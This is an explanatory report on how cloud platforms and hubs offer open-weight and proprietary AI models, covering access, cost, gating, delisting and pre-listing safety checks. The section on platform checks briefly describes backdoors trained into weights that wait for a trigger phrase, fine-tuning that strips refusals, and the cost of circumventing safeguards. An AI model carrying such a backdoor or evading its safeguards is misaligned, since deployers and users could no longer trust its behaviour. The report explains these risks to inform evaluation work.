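# Open-weight and proprietary AI models on one platform: access, safety review and developer choice

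## What are open-weight and proprietary models, and what kinds of platform host both?

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and change. A proprietary model is available only as a service, run by its developer or by hosts the developer chooses. The large cloud companies now offer both kinds in a single list, often through the same programming interface and on the same bill. Other platforms include sites that distribute model files and intermediaries that pass each request to a company running the model.

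Most of the models discussed here are foundation models, large models that a developer trains on broad data and that other people then adapt or build products on. Training produces the weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has roughly 120 billion of them, hence the "120b" in its name. The weights and the code that describes how they fit together are enough to make the model work. Inference means running the finished model on a new input. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often short words or parts of longer ones, and services usually charge by the token. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data, which changes the weights. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own discharge letters, while someone else might fine-tune the same model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests.

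Anyone with the weights can do either without asking permission, while someone who only has an account with a service is limited to what the service allows.

### From closed service to full release

There are several levels of access between a closed service and full openness. With the most closed services, customers send text and get text back, and the developer keeps everything else. Some services also sell fine-tuning. Microsoft offers it for certain models in its cloud, so customers can adapt a model to their own data even when they can't access its weights. In an open-weight release, the developer provides the weights but usually discloses little about how it made them.

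A few developers publish the training data too. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026), a non-profit research institute, does so as a matter of policy, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face has given it nearly two petabytes of storage for its models and datasets. Mozilla's survey *The state of open source AI* (2026) reports that a public consortium in Switzerland released the weights, data and training code of a national model.

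People commonly call all downloadable models "open source", which overstates what most releases contain. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a separate definition for AI. Under it, people must be free to use a system for any purpose and to study, modify and share it. The developer must supply what they need to modify it, including the weights, on approved terms, and the complete code for training and running the system, including the code that filtered the data. The most demanding requirement is "data information", a full description of where the training data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. The description must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer must also list the data that others can get, free or for a fee, and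 say where to get them.

The developer does not have to release the data. The Open Source Initiative defends this choice in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a set of answers to common questions, arguing that a stricter rule would limit open-source AI to a tiny niche. It says users can still learn from the processing code and the description, and then build on them with their own private data.

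Even this softer requirement goes well beyond current practice. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none includes the data recipe. Mozilla chose the sixteen, so the result describes well-known models, not every release. Mozilla also campaigns for open-source AI, so the result is unwelcome to it, which is some reason to trust the finding. The caption confusingly lists the ten points of OSI's older software definition, which has no data requirement; that requirement comes from the AI definition.

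Half of the ten most used models in Mozilla's survey carry a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), but OSI's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* warns that this does not mean they meet its definition of open source AI. A licence only governs what people may do with the files they receive, and the developer may have left others out.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) use the terms in the same way in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They write that most frontier models regarded as open source are only open-weight, because the release doesn't include the datasets and training pipeline. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open-weight models.

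Without the missing data, a researcher cannot reproduce the training from start to finish. But a company needs only the weights to run the model on its own machines, as does a person who wants to remove its safeguards. Tse and colleagues also stress that a developer can open a proprietary model at any time but cannot close a model once its weights are released.

### Catalogues, hubs and routers

A model catalogue is a cloud provider's list of models that customers can run in its service. Amazon Bedrock, the catalogue of Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, offers both open-weight and proprietary models. AWS's *Models at a glance* lists models from nineteen developers in one table, arranged by developer rather than by openness. The proprietary models include Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT-6 and xAI's Grok. The open-weight models include Moonshot's Kimi K3 and models from DeepSeek, Qwen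 and Z.AI. OpenAI's entry contains both kinds. AWS advertises that customers can swap one model for another without rewriting code.

Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent, holds over 1,900 models, according to Microsoft's documentation for the older "classic" version of its portal. Microsoft groups them by who is responsible for the sale. It hosts and sells one group under its own terms, after an internal review. The other group, which contains the vast majority, comes from partners and the wider community and includes both Anthropic's proprietary Claude models and hundreds of open models from Hugging Face.

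Google's catalogue is Model Garden, part of the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Older accounts place it in Vertex AI, which Google folded into the new platform on 22 April 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). Google Cloud's *Model Garden on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes the catalogue as a curated set of more than 200 models, so the catalogue's size is not comparable with Microsoft's total. Google does not group its models by openness either. It lists Gemma, its open-weight family, under its own models with the proprietary Gemini, and it counts Mistral, a French developer with many open-weight releases, as a partner along with Anthropic. Customers who care whether a model's weights are public therefore have to check the individual model.

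Customers pay for catalogue models in two main ways. Under what Microsoft calls serverless deployment, the cloud company runs the model on machines it manages, and the customer usually pays by the token. Under managed compute, the customer pays for time on dedicated virtual machines loaded with the model's weights. Google likewise bills customers for the computing they use to tune or deploy an open model, according to Google Cloud's *Explore models*.

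A model hub distributes model files. The main example is Hugging Face, which holds over 3 million models, according to its *Hub documentation*, and which Nvidia is to buy, as Angelo reported in *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion* (2026). Users upload weights to a repository, a folder that keeps a history of every change, and other users download them. A model card in the repository describes the model's limitations and biases. A hub cannot distribute a proprietary model if its developer will not release the weights, but platforms that host both kinds of model still draw on hubs. Microsoft and Google both let customers deploy models from Hugging Face inside their own catalogues.

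A router passes each request to one of many models or hosts. OpenRouter, which the payments company Stripe agreed to buy in August 2026, gives application developers one interface and one prepaid balance for models from many companies. OpenRouter's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the service as a proxy, which forwards each request to another company to complete. OpenRouter says it adds no markup to the hosts' prices and earns money from a fee when customers buy credit.

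One company can do several of these jobs. Hugging Face also sells access to running models through a service called Inference Providers. The hosts that OpenRouter uses include the Google and Microsoft clouds.

### One request and the four parties to it

Suppose a small company sells a homework app built on Gemma 4 31B, one of Google's open-weight models. When a pupil types a question, the app adds its own instructions, the model's name and the company's access key, then sends everything to OpenRouter.

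Several hosts may offer the same model, so OpenRouter has to pick one. Its default method, which OpenRouter's *Provider routing* sets out, is to estimate what a good response would really cost at each host, using recent traffic. The estimate takes in:

- the price that the host charges in practice, after savings on text it has already processed
- how fast the answer comes, and how long the user waits for it to start
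- how often the host turns requests away because it is full, or fails to complete them
- whether the output is well formed when the model calls an outside tool

A faster host can charge more and still rank above a cheaper one. Hosts ranked at or near the top get most of the traffic, and OpenRouter picks one at random in proportion to those shares. Suppose it picks DeepInfra, which runs open-weight models for others. DeepInfra's machines already hold Gemma's weights. They process the pupil's question and produce an answer token by token, which OpenRouter passes back to the pupil's app. If DeepInfra returns an error, OpenRouter picks again from the remaining hosts, and the pupil may not notice. DeepInfra reports the number of tokens, and OpenRouter deducts the cost from the app company's credit.

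Google is the model developer here, DeepInfra the host, the small company the application developer and the pupil the end user. Google takes no part in the exchange. It trained Gemma and published the weights, and the question never passes through its systems. With other arrangements the same roles fall to different companies:

| Arrangement | Model developer | Host | Who bills the application developer |
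|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B through OpenRouter | Google | DeepInfra or another host | OpenRouter |
| Gemma 4 31B on Amazon Bedrock | Google | AWS | AWS |
| Gemma 4 31B on the company's own machines | Google | The application developer | Nobody, beyond the cost of the machines |
| GPT-5 mini through OpenRouter, restricted to Microsoft's cloud | OpenAI | Microsoft | OpenRouter |

Microsoft can host GPT-5 mini, a proprietary model, because OpenAI has agreed, while AWS and DeepInfra can host Gemma because Google published its weights. The two cases look almost identical to the homework company, which changes the model's name in its code and keeps the rest of the request much the same.

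When customers use a model through Foundry's serverless option, Microsoft says the model's provider sets the price and licence terms, while Microsoft manages the machines and processes the data. Microsoft leaves customers responsible for choosing a suitable model and using it lawfully.

### How the mixed catalogue came about

Cloud catalogues already carried some open-weight models in the summer of 2025. AWS, for example, offered models from DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral. In August, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. AWS, Microsoft and Google all offered them within days, according to AWSInsider's *AWS Jumps on OpenAI's gpt-oss Open-Weight AI Model Bandwagon*. Microsoft and AWS announced the additions, while Google seems to have added the models to Model Garden without an announcement.

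Open weights can let a cloud company offer models from a competitor's partner. Microsoft was a key partner for OpenAI's proprietary models when the open-weight release allowed AWS and Google to offer OpenAI models too. AWS presented OpenAI as its newest open-weight provider, and Bedrock has since added OpenAI's proprietary models.

AWS then added eighteen open-weight models to Bedrock on 2 December 2025, its largest expansion up to that point, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds 18 fully managed open weight models* (2025). Seven came from Mistral and three from Google, with the rest from Nvidia, OpenAI, Qwen, MiniMax and Moonshot. This brought Bedrock's total to nearly 100 models, Ticong reported in *Amazon Bedrock Adds 18 Open-Weight Models* (2025). AWS added six more on 10 February 2026, all from Chinese developers: DeepSeek V3.2, MiniMax M2.1, GLM 4.7 and its lighter Flash version,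 Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3 Coder Next.

The pace was partly due to technical changes. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026) says that a new inference engine, Project Mantle, made it simpler and faster to add models to the service. The engine also accepts requests in the format OpenAI designed for its own interface. OpenRouter uses the same format, so developers can move an application between the two services with few code changes. AWS now says it offers hundreds of models, and its parent company has begun to publish weights of its own, starting with Ergo, which Amazon (2026) released on 1 December.

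Platforms that host both kinds of model let a business use a Chinese open-weight model and an American proprietary one through a cloud account it already has, but only the proprietary developer can still decide who its customers are. Microsoft notes that the providers of partner and community models typically validate those models themselves, so a listing in a catalogue does not necessarily mean the platform has vetted the model. Switching between models has become easy, but application developers still have to judge when it is worthwhile. Mozilla puts the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones, at lower prices, and whether that gap matters depends on the product.

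## How does shared hosting change who can use a model?

The Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model, on Hugging Face on 27 July 2026. Anyone can download them, but very few people have a machine that can run the model. Most people could use it only when companies with suitable hardware began to host it. Each host decides where it offers the model and on what terms. Developers of proprietary models also set terms, which apply on every host.

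### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which is another word for weights. Moonshot distributes them in a compressed format that uses about 4 bits for each one. There are eight bits in a byte, so the weights should fill:

2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

The actual files are somewhat larger. Hyperstack, which rents out computing hardware, downloaded them and measured 1,561 gigabytes (GB). Formats of this kind also store scaling factors, and developers often keep some parts of a model at higher precision, which probably explains the difference.

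A disk of that size is cheap, but to answer at a useful speed, a model's weights have to be in the memory of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Nvidia's H100, which cloud providers still rent out widely, has 80 GB, so 1,400 GB of weights need at least 18 of these chips, or 20 at the size Hyperstack measured. AMD's MI300X has 192 GB, so eight would hold the theoretical 1,400 GB, though the real files would take up nearly all of their memory.

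Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for any one token. The model consists largely of 896 "experts", separate blocks of weights, and uses 16 of them for each token. This saves much computation but not much memory, because the next token may need different experts. The GPUs also need room for the conversation, which can run to a million tokens. AWS therefore tells customers to use a server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, which have more memory than either of the others.

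AWS requires customers to reserve such a server for a set period, so they can't switch one on whenever they want. They then build a cluster and install software that downloads the weights from Hugging Face and serves the model. Hyperstack's test cost $64 an hour at its spot rate, a discounted price for spare capacity. At that rate, thirty days of continuous use would cost about $46,000.

Hosting a model also takes labour. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, offered Kimi K3 on the day the weights came out. Dieu and Murthy (2026) explain in *Under the Hood* that this took work across several teams and help from Moonshot, Nvidia, AMD and two other companies.

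Some organisations will still want to run a model themselves. AWS's *Deploying Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod with vLLM*, a guide to running another very large open-weight model, lists the benefits as keeping data on the customer's own infrastructure, being able to change how the model runs, and avoiding per-token charges.

For light use, paying by the token is far cheaper than renting a server. On 5 October 2026, ModelIndex.ai's *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 26 companies that sold access to the model, including Wafer, which charged $0.70 per million tokens of input and $15 per million tokens of output. At those prices, a request with 2,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, including the reasoning that Kimi K3 always writes first, costs about 1.6 cents. Hyperstack's server costs $64 an hour, enough to buy about 3,900 such requests, so a company would have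 to send more than one a second, day and night, before the server became cheaper. A small company sending a few thousand requests a day would pay perhaps $50 a day.

Bedrock listed the model in September, about eight weeks after its release, according to the AWS announcements collected in Releasebot's *Amazon Web Services Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Lü (2026) reported in *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* that Moonshot gets a share of the revenue from such listings.

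Until then, AWS customers had the right to use Kimi K3 but no simple way to do it in their existing accounts, because an open licence allows any host to offer a model but does not require one to. Bedrock has an import service for customers who bring their own weights, but according to *AWS Deployment Reference* (2026), as of 12 August it accepted only certain model designs. Kimi K3 was excluded because of its design, not its size. Microsoft's customers had a much shorter wait, because the hosting company Fireworks AI offered the model through Foundry within three days of the release, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026).

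### What a catalogue takes off the customer's hands

AWS says customers can use a model in the Bedrock catalogue without "provisioning infrastructure, hosting model weights, or operating inference stacks". An inference stack is the software that loads the weights and processes requests.

Microsoft sells a service that falls between shared hosting and a bare server. Microsoft's *Announcing Foundry Managed Compute* (2026) introduced the service, Foundry Managed Compute, as a preview in June. It runs open-weight models on GPUs that the customer pays for by the hour. The customer picks a model, a type of GPU and a template, which fixes settings such as how much text the model can handle at once. Microsoft works out how many GPUs the model needs, installs the software and keeps it patched.

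Qwen3-32B, a much smaller open-weight model, fits on one H100, because its 32 billion parameters fill 64 GB at 16 bits each, a common format. Microsoft charges $7.91 an hour for that chip, or about $190 a day. A template that lets the same model read longer texts uses two H100s and costs twice as much. Microsoft's ordinary GPU servers of this class come with eight chips, so a company that rented one for Qwen3-32B alone would leave seven idle. The price per chip is the same either way, so customers save by not paying for idle chips and by using less of their engineers' time.

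That helps a company that can afford one or two GPUs but has nobody to run them. It doesn't help much with Kimi K3. Microsoft gives each copy of a model at most eight GPUs, and eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, less than half of what the weights need. Even eight MI300X chips would have almost no memory left for users' conversations after loading the weights.

Many large organisations find paperwork a bigger obstacle than hardware. AWS GovCloud (US) is a separate set of data centres for American government agencies and their contractors, where US citizens run the systems and the data stays in the country. An agency that wants to send controlled information to a new AI company would normally have to vet that company first. AWS says that an agency in GovCloud can use models from several developers through Bedrock "with no additional procurement or vendor onboarding", and that its applications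 inherit AWS's existing security approvals. AWS gives the example of a defence system in which a small model classifies sensor data, a reasoning model writes threat assessments and a third model patches software.

This is a sales pitch, and AWS qualifies it by telling customers to check which models are authorised for which level of security. Still, the argument applies to both open-weight and proprietary models. GovCloud offers OpenAI's open-weight and proprietary models, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. An agency could download the open-weight models itself, but it would then need to get its own installation approved.

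European customers can make a similar arrangement. AWS offers Google's Gemma 4 in its European Sovereign Cloud, a separate cloud whose first data centres are in Brandenburg. AWS says requests to the model never leave that region.

### What the host adds

Using an open-weight model through a host's catalogue comes with conditions that running a downloaded copy doesn't, the most basic being an account with the host. Bedrock has more than 225,000 active customers, according to AWS's *ICYMI* (2026), so a single listing can reach a very large audience, including people who couldn't run the model themselves and some who may want to misuse it.

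Access also depends on location, because cloud companies add models region by region. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for the latest open-weight models in Asia Pacific* (2026) announced in February that models from DeepSeek, Google, Mistral, Moonshot and others were available in Sydney. An Australian company that must keep its data in the country could have downloaded many of these models earlier, but it couldn't use them on Bedrock in Sydney until AWS added them there.

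The GovCloud catalogue is also narrower than the main one. AWS names model families from Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and mentions other models without naming them. None of the named families comes from a Chinese developer, while the main catalogue has models from several. Government policy and the host's commercial judgement can both influence such a selection.

The customer's employer may restrict access further. Microsoft lets administrators limit staff to deploying models on an approved list. AWS made its defaults more permissive in October 2025, when it changed its standard full-access policy to let anyone with that policy use every serverless model on Bedrock, according to AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*. Companies that want tighter control have to set up the restrictions themselves.

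Hosts add their own terms of use. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 from Moonshot's page needs to follow only Moonshot's licence, a modified version of the permissive MIT licence. Nvidia (2026) offers the same model as a trial service, where users must also accept Nvidia's trial terms and its agreement for open models. A host can close the account of a user who breaks its terms, but it has no control over copies of the model on other people's machines.

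### Gated weights

Some publishers on Hugging Face gate their models, which means users must log in, share their contact details and accept the publisher's terms before downloading the files. The publisher can approve requests automatically or review each one. Gating gives the publisher a record of who has the weights and a chance to refuse requests, but it can't stop an approved user from sharing the files.

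Gating can carry over to a cloud service if the service downloads the model using the customer's credentials, as in Microsoft's older method of deploying Hugging Face models. The customer first gets the publisher's approval on Hugging Face, then stores a personal access token (a kind of password) in Microsoft's cloud, Azure. Azure presents the token when it fetches the weights, and the download fails if the publisher hasn't approved the customer.

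In Foundry Managed Compute, by contrast, Microsoft downloads each model once, stores it in Azure and deploys every customer's copy from there (Hugging Face, 2026). Customers can therefore run a model inside a private network that has no connection to Hugging Face. This is useful for security, but because Microsoft downloads the model, a check at the point of download applies to Microsoft and not to its customers. Hugging Face says that Microsoft reviews each model's licence against its own distribution policy, but does not describe publishers approving individual customers. For gating to still work, Microsoft would have to collect the approvals itself or leave gated models out of the collection.

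### How developers ration proprietary models

A proprietary developer can attach conditions to each use of a model. Anthropic does this by selling one model in two versions, as described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 is on general release and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.2 is for organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research, which have to apply for access. If a security company needs a model that will write a working attack to test a client's defences, Anthropic can provide one without releasing that version to everybody.

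Access to a model can also be rationed this way in a shared catalogue. According to daily.dev, an earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview, appeared on Bedrock in April 2026 as a gated research preview for security teams, so an ordinary Bedrock account was not enough to use it.

General release can also come with conditions. When Fable 5.1 became available on Bedrock in September, Anthropic classed it as a "Covered Model", a category with extra rules on data retention, safety review and access on every host. On Bedrock, AWS may keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and Amazon staff may read them (AWS, 2026). A law firm that has promised its clients that no outsider will keep their documents might be unable to use the model. It could instead use Claude Opus 5, which Bedrock offers with no data retention by default. AWS and Anthropic are preparing an arrangement under which some customers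 could use Covered Models and still hold the data in their own part of the cloud.

Since 2 December 2026, customers have been able to run Claude in their own data centres, which was not possible with Anthropic's models before. The customer provides the building and the power, and AWS installs and operates the machines, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic bring Claude on-premises via AI Factories* (2026). Prompts and answers stay on site. Amazon names the Turkish bank Akbank and the Brazilian oil company Petrobras among the interested organisations.

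A customer using Claude through Bedrock gets something close to the privacy of self-hosting but few of its other freedoms. AWS manages the machines to security requirements set by Anthropic, and the customer has no licence to copy, alter or move the weights. That may not matter to a bank whose regulator cares only about where the data goes, but a research group that wants to study or retrain the model still needs open weights.

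### Withdrawal and delisting

Anthropic could withdraw a Claude model from everyone, subject to its contracts, by ending its own service and requiring its hosts to do the same. Moonshot could not withdraw Kimi K3 this way, because the other hosts and anyone else who downloaded the files would still have copies even if it closed its own service and deleted the files from Hugging Face. Each host would have to decide separately whether to drop the model.

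Something like this happened with an earlier Moonshot model, the original Kimi K2. Moonshot ended its own service for the model on 25 May 2026, according to LLM Reference's *Kimi K2 on AWS Bedrock* (2026), a page on a site that tracks where models are sold. In June the site still listed three providers. That may be too many, since one of them is Bedrock and AWS's own list does not include the original K2.

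Hosts also retire open-weight models as a matter of routine. AWS's *Kimi K2.5* gives 27 January 2027 as the earliest date on which Bedrock might remove that model, which will spend at least six months marked as "legacy" first. An application that depends on it will stop working on the day of removal, just as it would with a proprietary model. The difference is in what its owner can do about it:

| How the customer uses the model | Who can end the access | What the customer can do then |
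|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 on Bedrock | AWS | Use another host, or run the weights |
| Kimi K3 on rented GPUs | The company that owns the GPUs | Move the files to other machines |
| Claude Fable 5.2 on Bedrock | AWS or Anthropic | Use another host if only AWS has dropped it; otherwise change model |
| Claude in the customer's own data centre | AWS or Anthropic | Use Claude elsewhere if Anthropic still offers it; otherwise change model |

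Because 26 companies sell access to Kimi K3, most customers would only be inconvenienced if one of them stopped offering it. If all of them stopped, the weights would still be in circulation, but only organisations that could get eight B300 GPUs and the staff to run them could use the full-size model. A small company would lose access almost as completely as it would if a Claude model were withdrawn.

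## What does a platform check before it lists a model?

Cloud platforms sometimes test a model before listing it, but the tests differ. A platform can scan the model's files for malicious code (such as code that steals passwords), check how the model responds to harmful requests, or measure how well it answers questions about subjects such as biological weapons. A model that passes one test may fail another. For example, a model whose files contain no malicious code may still explain how to make a nerve agent.

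### File scans, behaviour tests and capability tests

Some formats for storing weights can also hold program code that runs as soon as someone loads the file. An attacker can hide malware in such a file and upload it under a name that resembles a well-known developer's. Dang, a vice-president at the security company HiddenLayer, co-wrote a post on Microsoft's website in May 2024 that describes this trick. The post also announced that Microsoft was using HiddenLayer's scanner, which makes four checks:

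- malware analysis, which looks for malicious code inside the model
- vulnerability assessment, which looks for security flaws, both published and new
- backdoor detection, which looks for signs of tampering, such as code that runs arbitrary commands or contacts other computers
- model integrity, which examines the model's layers and numbers for corruption or unexplained changes

These scans can find code that shouldn't be there, but they can't predict what the model will write. Even the backdoor check seems to search mainly for suspicious code. Someone can also plant a backdoor through training, by teaching a model to behave normally until it sees a particular phrase. The bad behaviour is then in the weights, so the file contains no malicious code to find. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) lists detecting backdoors in open-weight language models among the areas of expertise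 developed by the company's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses.

In a behaviour test, the tester sends the model prompts, such as a request for a convincing phishing email, and counts how often it complies. This can expose weak safeguards, but a good result applies only to the prompts tested. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates that finding a general way round a model's safeguards costs an attacker from $58 to more than $14,000, depending on the model. Users can also fine-tune an open-weight model until it stops refusing, so the result applies only to the version the developer released.

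A capability test measures what the model could do if it didn't refuse. Testers might set it exam questions about viruses, or give it a vulnerable computer network and see whether it can break in. This matters especially for open-weight models, because anyone who removes the refusals can use the abilities they blocked. But exam questions can't show whether an untrained person could turn the answers into a weapon, and a poor result may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough to bring out the model's ability.

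### Which models Microsoft scans

In *Securing generative AI models on Azure AI Foundry*, Microsoft says it runs the same four scans on its "highest-visibility models" before release. It doesn't define that phrase, but the model card shows whether a particular model has been scanned. The promise sounded broader in 2024, when Dang wrote that HiddenLayer scanned open models before they joined Microsoft's curated collection. The catalogue held over a thousand open models at the time. The scans did not cover models that customers imported directly from Hugging Face or had fine-tuned themselves. Microsoft may have narrowed the practice since then, or only described it more carefully.

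The scans mainly protect customers. Microsoft runs each model in a virtual machine, an isolated section of a server, and assumes that any software there may be hostile, so a malicious model has no special means of attacking Microsoft's own systems. Customers are more exposed because the model handles their data.

According to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, the company sells some models directly and scans their containers, the software packages that run them, for flaws that could leak data. Microsoft says it doesn't scan every model in the catalogue. It advises customers to put their deployments inside virtual networks, which can limit where a malicious model sends data, and to restrict which models their staff can deploy.

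In *When Open-Sourced models in Azure AI Foundry model catalog*, Ng (2025), a Microsoft employee, asked on the company's public help forum whether the lack of a scan made the model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 unsafe. This small open model converts sentences into numbers so that software can compare their meanings. Ng also asked whether Microsoft made any other checks, and whether it stored its own copy of the model or fetched the files from their source each time. No reply appears under the question.

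An unscanned model can be safe, and Microsoft acknowledges that no scan can detect everything malicious. It tells customers to base their trust in a model mainly on their trust in its provider, as they would with any other outside software. That is reasonable advice for a large company with a security department, but a small company may have chosen a cloud catalogue because it can't judge providers itself.

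### How Microsoft reviewed DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model, drew worldwide attention in January 2025, and Microsoft soon added it to a catalogue that already held more than 1,800 models. Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry* told customers that the model had undergone "rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations", including automated tests of its behaviour and extensive security reviews. Microsoft said elsewhere that experts had taken the software apart and examined its source code.

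The announcement gives no results, and it doesn't state how many prompts the testers used, which attacks they tried or what result would have kept R1 out of the catalogue. R1 may have done well, or Microsoft may have listed it despite poor results, relying on its default content filters.

Microsoft has also described the review in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In a post about security, Microsoft (2025) said R1 had undergone red teaming and safety evaluations "similar to other models" in Foundry. But in its account of the file scans, it described expert examination as an extra step for "especially high-visibility models like DeepSeek R1". Perhaps the other models went through a lighter version of the same process, but it is more plausible that R1 was an exception, because testing 1,800 models by hand would take a lot of work.

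When DeepSeek updated the model in May 2025, Microsoft began selling the new version, DeepSeek-R1-0528, directly. Microsoft said it had assessed this version's behaviour and carried out "automated security reviews", which could describe a much lighter process.

Microsoft checks the models it sells directly in an internal review that it says is based on its responsible AI standards, and it provides documents about each model's risks and limitations. It makes no such promise about partner and community models. An earlier version of Microsoft's catalogue overview listed "adherence to Microsoft's Responsible AI standards" among the characteristics of directly sold models, whereas the current version mentions only a review based on those standards. This may be only an editing change, but promising to review a model commits the company to less than promising that the model meets the standards.

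### What the safety leaderboard measures

Microsoft publishes some test results. In June 2025 it added safety to the leaderboards that rank Foundry's models by quality, cost and speed. Verdict (2025), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Sarah Bird, Microsoft's head of responsible AI, wanted customers to be able to "just directly shop and understand" the models.

The main safety ranking uses HarmBench, a public collection of prompts that ask for harmful content. The subjects include cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation, harassment and breach of copyright. Microsoft sends the prompts to a model and uses HarmBench's own evaluators to decide which answers are harmful. The score is the attack success rate:

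attack success rate = harmful answers ÷ prompts sent

A model that gives harmful answers to 12 of 200 prompts has a rate of 6%, and lower is better.

The name "attack success rate" is misleading, because the test contains no attacks. Microsoft's documentation explains that the testers send the prompts directly, without any strategy for getting round a refusal, and turn off Foundry's content filters so that the score reflects the model alone. A low rate therefore shows that the model usually refuses direct requests. Liu (2025) nevertheless told customers in *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry* that a low rate meant a model was "more robust against attacks".

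That is still useful to know, because most pupils who ask a homework app for anything harmful will ask outright. The score is much less informative about a determined attacker. It also doesn't measure helpfulness, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect 0%. Microsoft plots safety against quality on a separate chart, where such a model would show up as very low quality.

The overall score combines very different harms, so a model that recites copyrighted song lyrics could get the same score as one that gives advice on poisons. Customers can partly distinguish such models, because Microsoft also ranks models separately on copyright, standard harmful requests and requests whose harm depends on context.

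Microsoft bases the main ranking on HarmBench alone. ToxiGen and WMDP, two other public benchmarks, have separate rankings, although Verdict reported before the launch that the safety score would be based on them.

ToxiGen tests whether a model can recognise hate speech, including the kind that avoids obvious slurs. It contains toxic and harmless sentences about 13 minority groups, and the model has to tell them apart. Microsoft reports an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged sentences that really are toxic) with recall (the share of toxic sentences that the model flags):

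F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose there are 100 toxic sentences and the model flags 80 sentences, 60 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 score is about 0.67. A high score is useful to a company that wants a model to moderate comments, but it doesn't show that the model would refuse to write hate speech.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It is an indirect measure of knowledge that could help someone make a weapon or attack a computer system. The score is the average share of correct answers across the three subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. A model that scores 85% has more of the hazardous knowledge than one that scores 45%, so Microsoft treats the higher score as the worse result for safety, although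 customers would prefer the higher score on most other benchmarks.

Neither score shows how a model would respond to a request for help. The more knowledgeable model might reliably refuse, while the other might try to help and get things wrong. Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, also says that WMDP measures a model's dangerous knowledge, not the strength of its safeguards. The knowledge also has legitimate uses. Microsoft's quality index includes tests of chemistry and scientific reasoning, so a model that gets better at chemistry will probably rank higher on quality and look worse on WMDP.

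A low WMDP score can be misleading too. If a model refuses to answer a question, the scoring program presumably counts the answer as wrong, so a model that has the knowledge can still score low. Someone could then fine-tune an open-weight model to stop refusing and get that knowledge from it. Microsoft runs this test with its default filters on. These cover violence, self-harm, sexual content and hate, so they probably make little difference to questions about biology or computer security.

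Microsoft limits the leaderboards to selected general-purpose text models and gives priority to those it sells directly, so most of the catalogue probably has no safety score. It also warns that public benchmarks can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, partly because many have become so easy that they no longer distinguish one model from another.

### Who tests for dangerous capabilities

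Microsoft has a more demanding procedure for its own most advanced models. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) begins with general benchmarks of abilities such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. If a model performs at the frontier, testers examine whether it could give serious help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or other severe threats. They may fine-tune the model or give it tools to bring out its full ability. They then rate each risk as low, medium, high or critical, and Microsoft does not release the model until safeguards have brought every rating to medium or below.

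The framework also covers other companies' models if Microsoft substantially fine-tunes them, meaning with more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If Microsoft doesn't know that figure, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. The framework doesn't list hosting another company's model as a trigger for testing, so hosting Kimi K3, for example, would not require Microsoft to test it. Microsoft may test such models anyway, but customers shouldn't assume that it does.

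Readers can see how Microsoft tested MAI-Image-1, its own image generator, but not what testers did with DeepSeek R1. According to the *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, the team first tested MAI-Image-1 without filters, then added filters for text and images. They tested it on internal sets of hostile prompts and a public benchmark, then reviewed risks to children separately. After that review they made the filters stricter, even though this also blocked some harmless pictures. For the next version, MAI-Image-2, people checked more than 2,000 images by hand. The report calls the number of potentially harmful images "very small" but gives no rate.

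The same report counts nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026. That figure does not show how many of the catalogue's models Microsoft reviewed.

### Do proprietary models get the same review?

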